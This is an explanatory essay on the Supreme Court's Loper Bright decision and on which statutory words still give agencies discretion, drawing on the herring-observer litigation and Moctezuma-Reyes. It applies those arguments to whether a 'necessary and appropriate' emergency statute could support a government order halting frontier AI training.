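# Statutes that grant agencies discretion after Loper Bright, and whether they could support an AI halt

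## What Loper Bright decided and what it left to agencies

On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended Chevron deference, the rule under which US federal courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court also accepted that Congress sometimes lets an agency choose among several lawful courses of action, and that judges must then respect the agency's choice. Lawyers disagree about how often Congress does this and what wording it requires. The disagreement matters most when the government applies an old statute to something new, as it probably would if it wanted to order a halt to the training of the most capable AI models.

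### Delegation and judicial review

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, such as the power to issue rules, license, inspect or fine. A grant of power to an agency or to the President is called a delegation. Some delegations leave little to decide, as when Congress sets a fee and an agency collects it. Others set a goal and leave most of the means open.

People harmed by an agency's action can usually challenge it in court, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs the court's review. Section 706 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2014), sets separate standards for law, fact and policy. The court "shall decide all relevant questions of law." It sets aside findings of fact, at least where the agency has held a formal hearing, only if they are "unsupported by substantial evidence." On policy, meaning the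 agency's choice of what to do, the court asks whether the choice was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion." For a rule about fishing boats, for example, whether Congress gave the agency power over boats of that kind is a question of law, how many fish they catch is a question of fact, and whether to inspect a third of them or half is a question of policy.

The line between questions of law and questions of fact is not always clear. In the 1940s the Court sometimes deferred when an agency applied a broad statutory word to facts it had found. In one case, the Court accepted the National Labor Relations Board's conclusion that newsboys were "employees" with a right to bargain collectively. In his majority opinion in Loper Bright, Chief Justice John Roberts treated these cases as exceptions tied closely to their facts and noted that the Court of that era had followed them only occasionally.

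### Chevron's two steps

The 1984 case *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* concerned the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued a rule that let states treat all the polluting equipment in one industrial grouping as one source. Six justices, a bare quorum, upheld the rule and set out a test for reviewing an agency's reading of a statute it administers.

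At step one, the court used the ordinary tools of interpretation to ask whether Congress had spoken directly to the precise question. If it had, Congress's answer controlled. If the statute was "silent or ambiguous," the court moved to step two and had to accept any "permissible" agency reading, even if the judge thought another reading was better.

The Court later explained the Chevron test by presuming that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute that an agency administers, it wants the agency to resolve it. The Court also narrowed the test over the years. From 2001, for instance, courts generally deferred only where Congress had given the agency power to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that power. The Supreme Court last deferred under the test in 2016, but lower courts continued to do so until Loper Bright overruled Chevron.

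Chevron also covered an older situation, in which Congress had expressly delegated authority to fill a gap. In those cases, the agency's regulation controlled unless it was "arbitrary, capricious, or manifestly contrary to the statute," according to the legal publisher Nolo's *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* entry. Chevron's major innovation was to treat mere silence or ambiguity as an implied delegation, which Loper Bright rejected.

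### The herring boats and the holding

The dispute that led the Supreme Court to overrule Chevron was about who pays for observers on fishing boats. Under the Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976, the National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Commerce Department, may require domestic vessels to carry observers who collect data for conservation. The Act requires three groups to pay for observers: foreign vessels, vessels in certain quota programs, and vessels in the North Pacific fisheries. It caps the fees for the last two groups at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It has no comparable terms for Atlantic herring boats.

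In 2020 the Service approved a rule that aimed to put observers on half of the herring trips by vessels with certain permits. If the Service required an observer on a trip but did not pay for one, the owner had to hire one. The Service estimated that this could cost an owner up to $710 a day and cut annual returns by up to 20 percent. Several family businesses sued in Washington, D.C. The owners of two larger boats, the *Relentless* and the *Persistence*, sued in Rhode Island. Their boats might have to carry an observer even on a trip that landed no herring.

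Both sides could draw support from Congress's silence. The fishermen argued that Congress had listed who pays and left them off the list. The government could point to the general expectation that a regulated business bears its own compliance costs. The federal appeals court in Washington found that the statute was not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the agency at step two. The appeals court in Boston also upheld the rule, without saying at which step.

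The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether to overrule or clarify Chevron. Six justices voted to overrule it. They held that the APA requires courts to use independent judgment in deciding whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority, and that a court may not defer to an agency's interpretation "simply because a statute is ambiguous." Past decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron remain precedent. The justices did not decide who pays for herring observers, and they sent both cases back to the lower courts. By then the Service had halted the program and reimbursed the fishermen, according to Dewey and Jenks (2024), in *Supreme Court Overturns Chevron Doctrine, Expands Power of Judiciary*. The justices also did not consider how to interpret another clause in the Magnuson-Stevens Act, which allows fishery plans to include other measures "determined to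 be necessary and appropriate" for conservation.

Courts may still give weight to an agency's interpretation of a statute under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). How much depends on how thorough the agency was, how sound its reasoning is, and how consistent its position has been. An interpretation carries the most weight if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has held to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. But Skidmore weight is only the "power to persuade," so a judge who is not persuaded rules against the agency. An agency that announced a new reading of a decades-old statute during a crisis could not expect courts to give that reading much weight, except on technical facts.

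### The passage on delegated discretion

The part of the opinion that matters most for agencies is one paragraph at the foot of page 17 and the few sentences after it. Nearly every later argument about agency discretion starts from that paragraph's wording. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill reads it citation by citation in *Unpacking the Most Important Paragraph in Loper Bright*, a title she takes from a remark by another professor, Chris Walker.

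Roberts began by granting that a statute an agency administers may, "of course," give that agency "a degree of discretion." The judge still reads the statute independently, as in any other case, but may find that its best reading, the single meaning the court reaches by its own judgment, lets the agency choose. The phrase "of course" indicates that Roberts saw nothing new in this. He had just quoted Louis Jaffe, a leading administrative law scholar of the mid-twentieth century, for the point that the court itself decides, "as a 'question of law,'" whether a statute leaves any discretion.

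Congress has "often" passed such statutes, Roberts went on, and he gave three kinds of example.

**Power to define a term.** Sometimes Congress expressly delegates to an agency the power to decide what a word means. The model is the Supreme Court's *Batterton v. Francis* (1977). Congress had provided welfare payments for children made needy by a father's "unemployment (as determined in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary)." The Secretary, who headed the federal health and welfare department, issued a regulation that let states exclude fathers who had lost their work through a strike or their own conduct. Lower courts struck it down because a man fired by his employer is unemployed in the ordinary sense of the word. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. It held that Congress had given the Secretary the "primary responsibility" for interpreting the term, so a court could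 not reject the regulation merely because it would have read the word differently. The Court contrasted this with the word "wages" elsewhere in the same Act, which Congress had not expressly left to the agency to define, and on which the agency's view carried only ordinary weight.

Footnote 5 of Loper Bright cites two more statutes that let an agency define a term. One exempts certain paid companions of elderly or infirm people from federal wage law, as the Secretary of Labor has "defined and delimited" the exemption's terms. The other requires a report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when a facility has a defect serious enough to endanger safety, and leaves the Commission to define that threshold by regulation. Roberts italicized the words about defining. Both are express delegations in the strict sense, and hardly anyone disputes them.

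The phrase **"fill up the details"** comes from the Supreme Court's 1825 decision in *Wayman v. Southard*, which concerned the power of federal courts, not agencies, to regulate their own procedure, down to the filing of pleadings and the return of writs. Chief Justice John Marshall distinguished "important subjects," which Congress must regulate entirely by itself, from subjects "of less interest," where it may make a general provision and let others complete it. He admitted that nobody had drawn the line exactly. Roberts cited no modern statute for this category, so it is uncertain whether the general power in many laws to make the rules needed to carry them out is enough. The phrase may also limit the subject matter that can be delegated. *Understanding Loper*, from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, suggests that a major question is the opposite of a detail, so this kind of delegation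 could never cover one.

**A flexible term.** Still other statutes let an agency regulate but limit it with a word like "reasonable" or "appropriate." Such a word, Roberts wrote, "leaves agencies with flexibility." Roberts took the quoted phrase about flexibility from *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a Supreme Court case the EPA lost even though its statute contained such a term. Footnote 6 gives two examples. Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA must limit discharges "whenever, in the judgment of" its Administrator, the discharges would interfere with certain water quality standards. Under the Clean Air Act, it must regulate power plants "if the Administrator finds such regulation is appropriate and necessary."

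The two footnoted statutes do not quite match the sentence they support. The water provision, as Roberts quoted it, contains neither "appropriate" nor "reasonable", and its flexibility comes from the reference to the Administrator's judgment. The air provision has a flexible term and also says who is to make the finding. So the examples leave open whether "appropriate" would give an agency flexibility if the statute did not say whose judgment counts. The case for "necessary" is weaker still, because the word appears only in the footnote, joined to "appropriate" by "and". A court could treat it as a similarly flexible term, or it could read the word more strictly and hold that a measure is necessary only if nothing milder would work. Aprill complains that the paragraph mixes narrow and broad delegations without explaining why the Court chose them, and she seems clearly right.

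### What the court still does

When the best reading of a statute is that it delegates discretion to an agency, the judge still has three tasks. The first is to recognize "constitutional delegations." Marshall wrote in Wayman that Congress may not delegate powers that are "strictly and exclusively legislative." The second is to fix the boundaries of the agency's authority. This is a question of law, and the agency gets no deference on it. Roberts wrote that a dispute over the scope of an agency's power is perhaps where giving way to the agency is "least appropriate."

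The court's remaining task is to check that the agency engaged in reasoned decisionmaking, which means weighing the relevant factors and reaching its result logically. A court will strike down a choice that ignores an important side of the problem, but not just because the judge would have chosen otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) likewise explains that policy choices Congress has left to an agency still get the APA's deferential "arbitrary and capricious" review, because Chevron never governed them.

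An invented statute shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose Congress creates a Lake Agency and enacts two sentences:

- A boating permit is valid for one season.
- The Agency may set such speed limits as it finds appropriate for the safety of swimmers.

"Season" is ambiguous because it could mean a quarter of the year or the boating season from May to October. But the statute has one best reading, and nothing in the sentence gives the Agency discretion to choose between the two. If the Agency says three months and the court concludes that the boating season is the better reading, the Agency loses. Under Chevron it would probably have won, since three months is a permissible meaning of the word.

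"Appropriate" is different, because no amount of study will show that the word means eight knots or twelve. The best reading of the second sentence is that the Agency chooses the number. If it chooses eight, a court that would have preferred ten must let eight stand. The Agency can still lose, though. It exceeds its authority if it sets a limit to keep the shore quiet for homeowners, because the statute allows limits only for "the safety of swimmers." Even if it acts for that purpose, it fails at reasoned decisionmaking if it never looks at its own accident records.

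In real statutes, a flexible term often has ambiguous words around it. A court decides for itself what those words mean (for example, whether "swimmers" includes people who fall off a dock), even where it leaves the final choice to the agency.

### Why ambiguity alone is not a delegation

The Supreme Court's opinion depends on the distinction between a term like "season," whose meaning courts decide, and a term like "appropriate," which gives an agency discretion. The Court gave several reasons for this distinction. The most technical comes from the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, in which Congress set deferential standards for reviewing an agency's factual findings and policy choices but none for its legal interpretations. That would be a strange omission if Congress had expected courts to defer on law too.

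Roberts also argued that a presumption about what Congress wants is legitimate only so far as it matches reality, and that Chevron's did not. A statute may be ambiguous because its drafters could not agree on an answer or never thought of the question, and many ambiguities, perhaps most, are accidental. Roberts quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had written in 1989 that an ambiguity is "simply not a delegation of law-interpreting power." Courts also interpret ambiguous statutes in cases that involve no agency. In those cases, nobody supposes that Congress has delegated anything, and the judge applies the best reading. Roberts saw no reason why an agency's involvement should change what the words mean.

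The government argued that agencies know their subjects better than judges do, that deference keeps federal law uniform, and that filling statutory gaps is policymaking. Roberts answered that a court can give an agency's expertise weight under Skidmore without being bound by it, that a uniform interpretation has little value if it is wrong, and that resolving an ambiguity is legal work even when it is hard. He also objected that after forty years no one could say how unclear a statute had to be before Chevron's step two began, and that some judges found ambiguity everywhere while others hardly ever did.

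Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, which two colleagues joined in whole or in part, is most persuasive when it discusses particular words. Dewey and Jenks list some of her examples, including when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" and how distinct a squirrel population must be to count as "distinct." In her view, Congress would want the agency to answer such questions, and the APA does not forbid courts to let it. The squirrel example is awkward for the majority because "distinct," like "appropriate," is a matter of degree. It could be an ambiguous word with a best reading or a flexible term that leaves the agency a range of choices. Roberts would have to answer that courts decide which it is, statute by statute, but he gave no test for doing so beyond the ordinary tools of interpretation. The argument has therefore shifted from how clear a statute must be to which words confer discretion.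 That may be an improvement, since the new question is at least about what Congress granted, but it is not obviously easier to answer.

### Major questions, emergency statutes and an AI halt

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), two years before Loper Bright. Statutory language that is clear enough to authorize an ordinary rule may therefore not be clear enough to authorize a rule of that significance.

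An emergency statute gives the executive extra powers in an emergency, or for national defense or security. The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, is an example. Congress tends to write such laws broadly because it cannot know what the next emergency will be.

An AI halt is a binding government order to temporarily stop training some or all frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems. Voluntary pauses by companies and restrictions on selling or exporting existing models do not count.

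Both sides in a dispute over an AI halt order could cite Loper Bright. Roberts accepted on page 17 that a word like "appropriate" can give an agency real discretion. On page 27, while listing the exceptions to Chevron, he repeated that Congress rarely grants extraordinary regulatory power through "modest words" or "vague terms." He did not explain how the two statements fit together. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, an August 2024 white paper from an environmental law center, listed the relation between delegated discretion and the major questions doctrine among the questions the decision left unclear.

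Could an emergency statute worded with "necessary" or "appropriate" give the government enough discretion to order an AI halt? If such an order failed in court, would the cause be the end of Chevron deference or the major questions doctrine, which predates Loper Bright and would have applied anyway?

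## The view that broad wording still gives agencies wide room

Many administrative lawyers think Loper Bright changed much less than the headlines suggested. Agencies get much of their discretion from broad words in their statutes, and these lawyers think Roberts's opinion left that discretion in place. Some of them think Chevron deference has come back under another name, while others think broad words never depended on Chevron at all. The two arguments support agency discretion under different kinds of statutory language.

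### Deference under a new name

Vermeule (2024), a Harvard law professor, predicted the outcome of Loper Bright in *The Deference Dilemma*, an article from April of that year, before the Court announced its decision. He described a Court facing two pressures. Congress keeps giving agencies broad and vague powers over highly technical subjects, and judges do not want to work out alone what those provisions require. But judges also want the public to see them deciding the law for themselves. Vermeule suggested that the Court could satisfy both demands by overruling Chevron and then finding, in statute after statute, that Congress had delegated the choice to the agency.

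The logic comes from Henry Monaghan, the Columbia law professor whose 1983 article Roberts quoted in the delegation passage. In Monaghan's view, a judge who decides every question of law independently may still conclude that Congress gave an agency the job of filling the gaps in a statute. Vermeule's *Chevron By Any Other Name*, a post responding to the decision, calls the result "Loper Bright delegation" and argues that it can accommodate most, and perhaps all, of the old Chevron regime.

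He borrows an example from Kagan's dissent. Congress told two agencies to reduce aircraft noise over Grand Canyon National Park to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet." Someone has to decide how much of the park must be quiet, and for how many hours a day. Under Chevron, a judge would have called the phrase ambiguous and accepted any permissible answer from the agencies. After Loper Bright, the judge can still accept their figures by ruling that the best reading of the phrase lets the agencies choose them within a reasonable range.

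Vermeule later developed the argument in the *Supreme Court Review*, and The Regulatory Review's *Delegated Discretion is the New Deference* sets out the three supports he gives it there:

- Skidmore survives. A judge need not accept an agency's view under Skidmore, but in practice a judge who finds the subject hard can lean on the agency's expertise.
- So, he argues, does *NLRB v. Hearst Publications*, the 1944 case about the newsboys. Vermeule thinks Loper Bright moved deference on how a broad word applies to the facts into the review of policy choices.
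- The best reading of a statute may itself be that Congress delegated discretion. He expects "some large but uncertain fraction" of the interpretations that Chevron protected to receive much the same treatment under this heading.

Hearst is the weakest of these supports, since Roberts went out of his way to describe such cases as exceptions. Delegation is the strongest, and how far it reaches depends on whether a delegation can be implied. Vermeule thinks it can, on the general principle that "what a legislature may do explicitly, it can do implicitly." He grants that Roberts rejected the "wholesale" presumption that every ambiguity is a delegation. But he finds nothing in the opinion to stop a judge from finding an implied delegation "retail," in a particular statute, after reading it closely. (Critics answer that only an express grant should count, as in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's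 *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?*)

The opinion's wording gives Vermeule some support. Roberts used the word "expressly" only for statutes that let an agency define a term, and not for those with flexible terms. Sohoni (2025) likewise points out in *Chevron's Legacy* that none of the statutes Roberts cited contains magic words of delegation. But Vermeule goes too far when he adds that replacing a general presumption of delegation with a statute-by-statute inquiry will hardly matter because judges always had to look for ambiguity one statute at a time. The presumption settled close cases under Chevron, because a judge who could not tell what Congress wanted had to side with the agency. Now the government has to persuade that judge that Congress meant to delegate.

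Others go at least as far as Vermeule. In *Loper Bright's Disingenuity*, Coglianese and Froomkin (2025) apply the new framework to the facts of Chevron and conclude that the EPA would still have won. In *Chevron Deference Is Dead, Long Live Deference*, Beermann also thinks the Loper Bright opinion leaves room for deference, through the Skidmore factors, even though he had urged the Court to overrule Chevron fourteen years earlier.

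### Broad words are not ambiguous words

A narrower argument for the same view may be harder to answer. *Discretion Is Not (Chevron) Deference* (Goodson 2024) argues that Chevron applied only to ambiguous words, so ending it could not have affected words that are merely broad. "Stationary source" was ambiguous because it could mean a single smokestack, a whole group of polluting equipment, or both. "Appropriate" has no such rival meanings. Its meaning is clear enough, and it leaves a choice to someone. Goodson, the deputy director of a policy institute at New York University's law school, calls such terms "unambiguously open-ended" and regards them as explicit grants of power.

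He also distinguishes Chevron deference from discretion by the judge's reason for accepting the agency's decision. Under Chevron, the judge deferred out of respect for the agency's opinion about what the law meant. When a statute grants discretion, the judge has to accept the agency's decision because Congress gave that decision to the agency rather than the court.

Goodson's strongest support comes from Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Loper Bright majority and had distinguished specific terms from open-ended ones years earlier. In a 2016 article, written when he was an appeals court judge, Kavanaugh criticized Chevron and proposed that courts find the best reading of specific terms but still defer where a statute uses open-ended terms such as "reasonable," "appropriate," "feasible" or "practicable." In a 2019 Supreme Court opinion about regulations, he wrote that terms of this kind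 "afford agencies broad policy discretion." Goodson suspects that Kavanaugh contributed to the delegation passage. That is a guess, but the passage follows his earlier writing closely.

Lower courts have sometimes treated a grant of discretion as an ambiguity. In 2013, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the phrase "just and reasonable," which governs electricity rates, was ambiguous and triggered Chevron. It then upheld the energy regulator's decision as a reasonable choice within a gap that Congress had left. Goodson thinks the court reached the right result but was wrong to call the phrase ambiguous. If so, the end of Chevron does not affect that decision or others like it.

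Goodson accepts that an agency's power has limits even when the statute uses open-ended words. He quotes a 1974 Supreme Court decision for the rule that courts measure the breadth of a power partly "by the purposes for which it was conferred," and he agrees that an agency must weigh all the relevant factors. He also admits a gray area between "reasonable" and "stationary source," where context must determine which kind of word Congress used. "Substantial restoration of the natural quiet" probably falls in that area. Vermeule would let a judge find an implied delegation in such a phrase, but Goodson's argument alone does not settle how to read it.

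### Delegation to interpret

*The Demise of Deference* (Merrill 2024), the *Harvard Law Review*'s main comment on the case, treats "independent judgment" as a term of art. Thomas Merrill of Columbia Law School writes that the judge always makes the final decision, but that the tools for reaching it now include three that favor agencies. The judge gives weight to early or consistent interpretations, applies the Skidmore factors, and asks whether the statute lets the agency adopt its own reasonable interpretation. Merrill calls this last possibility "delegation to interpret."

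When a court settles the best reading of a word, the meaning stays fixed. But when the best reading is that Congress left the matter to the agency, Merrill thinks the agency keeps some flexibility to adjust its interpretation over time. How much freedom agencies gain from this depends on how broadly the Supreme Court defines the category of statutes that delegate in this way. A broad definition would restore much of what agencies lost when Chevron was overruled, while a narrow one would leave them a small area of freedom.

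Merrill does not predict which will happen. He thinks modest judges could use the new framework to leave a good deal to agencies, but says modesty "does not characterize the current Justices" in the majority. He also doubts that Chevron helped agencies as much as its supporters and critics supposed. Agencies won more often in cases that cited Chevron, but this may be because judges cited it when they already meant to uphold the agency. If Chevron had little effect, overruling it should not change much. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Center for Progressive Reform, 2026) reports an emerging consensus that rhetoric has so far changed more than results.

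### How often Congress writes this way

Roberts wrote that Congress has "often" given agencies discretion, but he gave no number. In 2025, researchers at Harvard Law School built a database that provides one for environmental and natural resources law. They read nine statutes, including the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the Mining Act of 1872, and recorded every provision that gives a federal agency a power or duty, more than 1,500 in all. For each, they noted the agency's task, whether it involves law, policy, fact or a mixture, which factors the agency must consider, and the key words. They then looked for the three kinds of grant that Roberts had described.

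| Kind of grant | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power to define a term | Nearly 40 provisions | The EPA defines the "best practicable control technology" for water pollution |
| Filling up the details: plans and programs | About 120 provisions | Recovery plans for endangered species |
| Filling up the details: standards | Over 210 provisions | Design and leak detection standards for underground storage tanks |
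| Flexible term: "appropriate" | About 130 appearances | Permit conditions that the EPA "deems appropriate" |
| Flexible term: "reasonable" | About 100 appearances | Testing at waste sites that the EPA "deems reasonable" |

The last two rows count words and the others count provisions, so the figures cannot be added up as shares of one total. Grants of power to define a term, the one kind that hardly anyone disputes, make up under 3 percent of the provisions. If courts accepted only that kind, agencies would lose most of the discretion that these statutes seem to give them. The researchers also suggest that phrases outside Roberts's examples, such as "in the judgment of" and "deems necessary," fit his idea equally well.

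The database is limited as evidence for the broad view. The researchers worked from the plain text and did not account for how courts have interpreted it. The provisions also vary widely in how much discretion they give. One requires the EPA to study the risks of living in Love Canal, a contaminated neighborhood in New York State, and lists what the study must assess. Another requires it to publish guidelines on solid waste, with little further instruction. Most often, Congress gave an agency a substantial decision and told it which factors to consider, which limits its discretion. A skeptic could also read the high counts as evidence against the broad view, since drafters who use "appropriate" 130 times in nine statutes may be writing out of habit rather than deliberately granting power.

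### The herring rule without Chevron

The dispute that ended Chevron soon tested this view. After the Supreme Court's decision, *Relentless* went back to William Smith, the federal judge in Rhode Island who had upheld the herring rule under Chevron in 2021. Both sides agreed that the only remaining issue was whether the Magnuson-Stevens Act authorized the rule. On July 15, 2025, in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, Smith upheld the rule again, this time using his own judgment.

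The rule was fairly mild. The government already paid for observers on some herring trips, and the rule made owners pay for enough extra monitoring to cover half of all herring trips. Owners paid the monitors' daily wages and travel, while the Fisheries Service paid for training and data processing. The Service waived the requirement when no monitor was available or when the planned landing was less than fifty metric tons of herring.

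One of Smith's two grounds was the provision that lets a fishery plan require vessels to carry observers. The fishermen did not dispute that power but objected to paying for the observers. Smith answered that, under what an earlier appeals court opinion had called the "default norm," the government does not reimburse businesses for the cost of obeying a valid regulation.

His other ground was the catch-all clause, which the Supreme Court had not ruled on. It allows a plan to include other measures that "are determined to be necessary and appropriate" for conserving and managing the fishery. Smith held that this clause delegates "a large degree of discretionary authority," and he cited Roberts's remark that Congress often delegates such discretion. Loper Bright leaves courts to determine the limits of that power and whether the agency reasoned soundly. Smith found the limits in the Act's ten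 national standards for fishery management, a statute that protects small businesses, and the Constitution. He reaffirmed his and the appeals court's earlier conclusion that the rule stayed within those limits and rested on sound reasoning.

Smith also found support in another section of the Act, which lets the Service penalize a vessel owner who fails to pay for observer services. He reasoned that this penalty would make little sense if owners never had to pay. The fishermen replied that it concerned only foreign vessels, for which Congress had expressly provided industry funding, but Smith saw no such limit in the text. The fishermen also argued that "necessary and appropriate" does not let the government do whatever it wants at sea. "True enough," Smith wrote, but he thought their reading would leave the clause with no effect.

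In *Fishermen's Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld*, Mills (2025) called the ruling an early indication of how courts may exercise independent judgment. The ruling is a good example for Vermeule because the same judge upheld the same rule with and without Chevron. It also bears on whether a statute must specify who makes a determination. Smith read the clause as a grant to the Service, even though it refers to measures that "are determined to be" necessary and appropriate without naming who determines this.

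However, he analyzed the catch-all clause only briefly. He took all its limits from outside the clause and never asked what "necessary" requires, or whether making owners pay was necessary for conserving herring. He also relied several times on the 2023 appeals court opinion in the same case, which that court had since withdrawn. Because he could also rely on the observer provision, the ruling does not show that "necessary and appropriate" would have been enough on its own.

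### The appeals, and the agency's second thoughts

The fishermen appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance, in *After Ending Chevron Deference, NCLA Asks First Circuit to Reel in Illegal* (2025), accused Smith of ignoring the Supreme Court's warning that silence does not give administrators power. Seven outside groups filed briefs. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), whose senior counsel also represents the *Loper Bright* fishermen, argued that Smith had not decided the legal questions afresh. It also argued that the power to place a monitor on a boat does not include the power to make the crew's employer pay the monitor's salary, and that industry funding is not a "necessary and appropriate" measure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) stressed that courts must set the limits of a delegation and that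 the Constitution requires them to rein in excessive delegations.

The objection about where the Service's discretion ends is the most serious, because it applies even if the clause grants discretion. Observers collect data that help to conserve fish, but who pays for them affects conservation only indirectly, through the number of observers the Service can afford. The First Circuit could hold that this indirect link is enough because the clause is worded so broadly, or it could hold that the clause covers fishing practices and not the Service's budget.

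The government, meanwhile, has lost interest in the rule. In April 2026, the New England Fishery Management Council (2026), which drafts the region's fishery plans, reviewed a request to rescind industry-funded monitoring and left its work plan unchanged. On May 1, the head of the Fisheries Service asked the council to reconsider and to "revise and potentially withdraw" the provisions, E&E News' *NOAA Fisheries wants to ditch Atlantic herring monitors* reported. He warned that the Secretary of Commerce might otherwise step in. According to Saving Seafood (2026), he gave practical reasons: the provisions were unused and not achieving their goals, and the Service was unlikely to have the money to support them. The request was on the agenda for the council's June meeting.

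His letter did not mention the end of Chevron, an omission that the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026) described as somewhat surprising. It also did not cite the executive order that tells agencies to rescind rules not based on the best reading of a statute. The government thus defended its power to make owners pay while it tried to stop using that power. These positions are consistent because an agency with discretion to adopt a measure usually has discretion to drop it.

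Neither appeals court appears to have ruled by December 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on *Relentless* lists the case as pending. The appeals court in Washington had put *Loper Bright* on hold by January, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2026). If the government withdraws the rule first, the courts may dismiss both cases as moot, leaving Smith's reading of "necessary and appropriate" without a full review on appeal.

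### An emergency statute in the same words

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce ordered an AI halt under a hypothetical emergency statute that authorizes "such measures as the Secretary finds necessary and appropriate for the national defense." On the broad view, a court would take much the same approach as Smith. It would hold that the phrase gives the Secretary discretion, then ask whether the order served the national defense and respected any other limits in the statute. It would also ask whether the Secretary had weighed the relevant factors, including the cost to the companies and the milder measures available. It would not ask whether a halt was the best response to the danger.

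The order's novelty would also hurt the government's case less than it would under Skidmore, where courts give little weight to a new reading of an old statute. The Secretary would be making a new choice under a statute whose meaning had not changed.

Even on this view, the order could fail because of the words around the flexible term. If the statute covered only measures concerning "industrial facilities," a court would have to decide whether a data center used for training is one. Goodson's argument would not help the government there, because "facility" is a term like "stationary source." Vermeule's argument might help, but only if the court found that Congress had implicitly left the question to the Secretary.

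*Relentless* is also a much easier case than an AI halt would be. The Act gave the Service express power over observers, and the catch-all clause supported a rule about who pays for them. A halt would have no such express power behind it and would rest on the general words alone. Vermeule expects most judges to keep deferring because they know how little they understand technical subjects, which would favor the government in a dispute about training runs. But The Regulatory Review also reports his suggestion that the "mood" of Loper Bright may embolden lower courts to withhold deference in exceptional cases, and an order to stop training frontier AI models would surely be one.

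## The view that only narrow and express grants count

Other judges and lawyers read the passage on delegated discretion as covering far less than Vermeule does. They argue that if every broad word gave an agency discretion, the Court would have overruled Chevron and restored it in the same opinion. They would require the statute's text to grant the discretion, although they disagree about which words do so.

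### Judge Thapar's test

The leading opinion for this view is the Sixth Circuit's *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024), which Judge Amul Thapar wrote six months after Loper Bright. The government wanted to deport Miguel Angel Moctezuma-Reyes, a Mexican citizen who had entered the United States illegally in 2005. The Attorney General may cancel a deportation if the person has lived in the country for ten years, has good moral character and has no convictions for certain crimes. The person must also show that leaving would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to a spouse, parent or child who is a citizen or permanent resident. Two of Moctezuma-Reyes's sons, aged 14 and 7, were citizens, but an immigration judge and the Board of Immigration Appeals concluded that their hardship would not meet that standard.

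The hardship phrase is about as vague as "appropriate," and the government asked the court to defer to the Board's reading of it. Thapar refused, pointing out that both statutes in Roberts's footnote 6 refer to what the agency "finds" or to its "judgment." The hardship clause has no such words, though Congress used similar ones nearby, in a provision that applies if the Secretary of Homeland Security is of "the opinion" that certain people would suffer extreme hardship. An earlier version of the hardship clause also depended on "the opinion of the Attorney General" until Congress removed those words. The Board could still choose whether to help an eligible person, because under the statute the Attorney General "may" cancel a removal, but it had no discretion over what makes a person eligible.

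From this, Thapar drew the general rule that a standard like "appropriate" or "reasonable" confers discretion only if Congress also refers to the agency's finding, judgment or opinion.

The drafting history is strong evidence that Congress gave the Board no discretion over this clause. The general rule is easier to dispute, because Roberts mentioned no finding or judgment in his sentence about flexible terms. The rule also made no difference to the outcome, since Moctezuma-Reyes lost under Thapar's reading of the phrase. Thapar read it to mean hardship significantly different from, or greater than, what a deported person's family normally suffers, which is nearly the Board's definition from 2001.

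Judge Jane Stranch, who agreed only with the result, objected that neither side had raised the question of the Board's discretion. She added that the Supreme Court and her own court had already enforced the Board's definition. She also said the majority had ignored the weight an agency's long-standing view can carry. Thapar answered that the court had to decide whether to defer because the government had asked it to. He added that *Skidmore* does not require judges to consult the agency. A law review comment also titled *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2025) calls the resulting framework unworkable.

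A later Supreme Court decision is also hard to reconcile with the rule. Federal law requires agencies to prepare a "detailed" statement of the environmental effects of certain projects, and it does not add "as the agency finds." In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference about what to put in the statement. Matthew Stephenson, a Harvard law professor, questions whether that decision is consistent with *Loper Bright*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation replies that a court still decides what "detailed" means, while choosing the particular details is a factual judgment that comes with the express duty to write the statement. The distinction is sensible, but by drawing it the foundation concedes that Congress can give an agency discretion by assigning it a task, without using any of Thapar's words.

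### What counts as express

The Foundation would allow deference only where Congress has expressly conferred discretion or explicitly limited judicial review, and it quotes Thapar at length with approval. But it also treats "reasonable" and "appropriate" as express grants, because it thinks the best meaning of such words is that the agency may choose among lawful options. The Foundation would therefore find discretion in a statute allowing "appropriate" speed limits, even if the statute never mentioned the agency's judgment. Thapar would not find discretion there, so the Foundation is closer to Goodson on this point.

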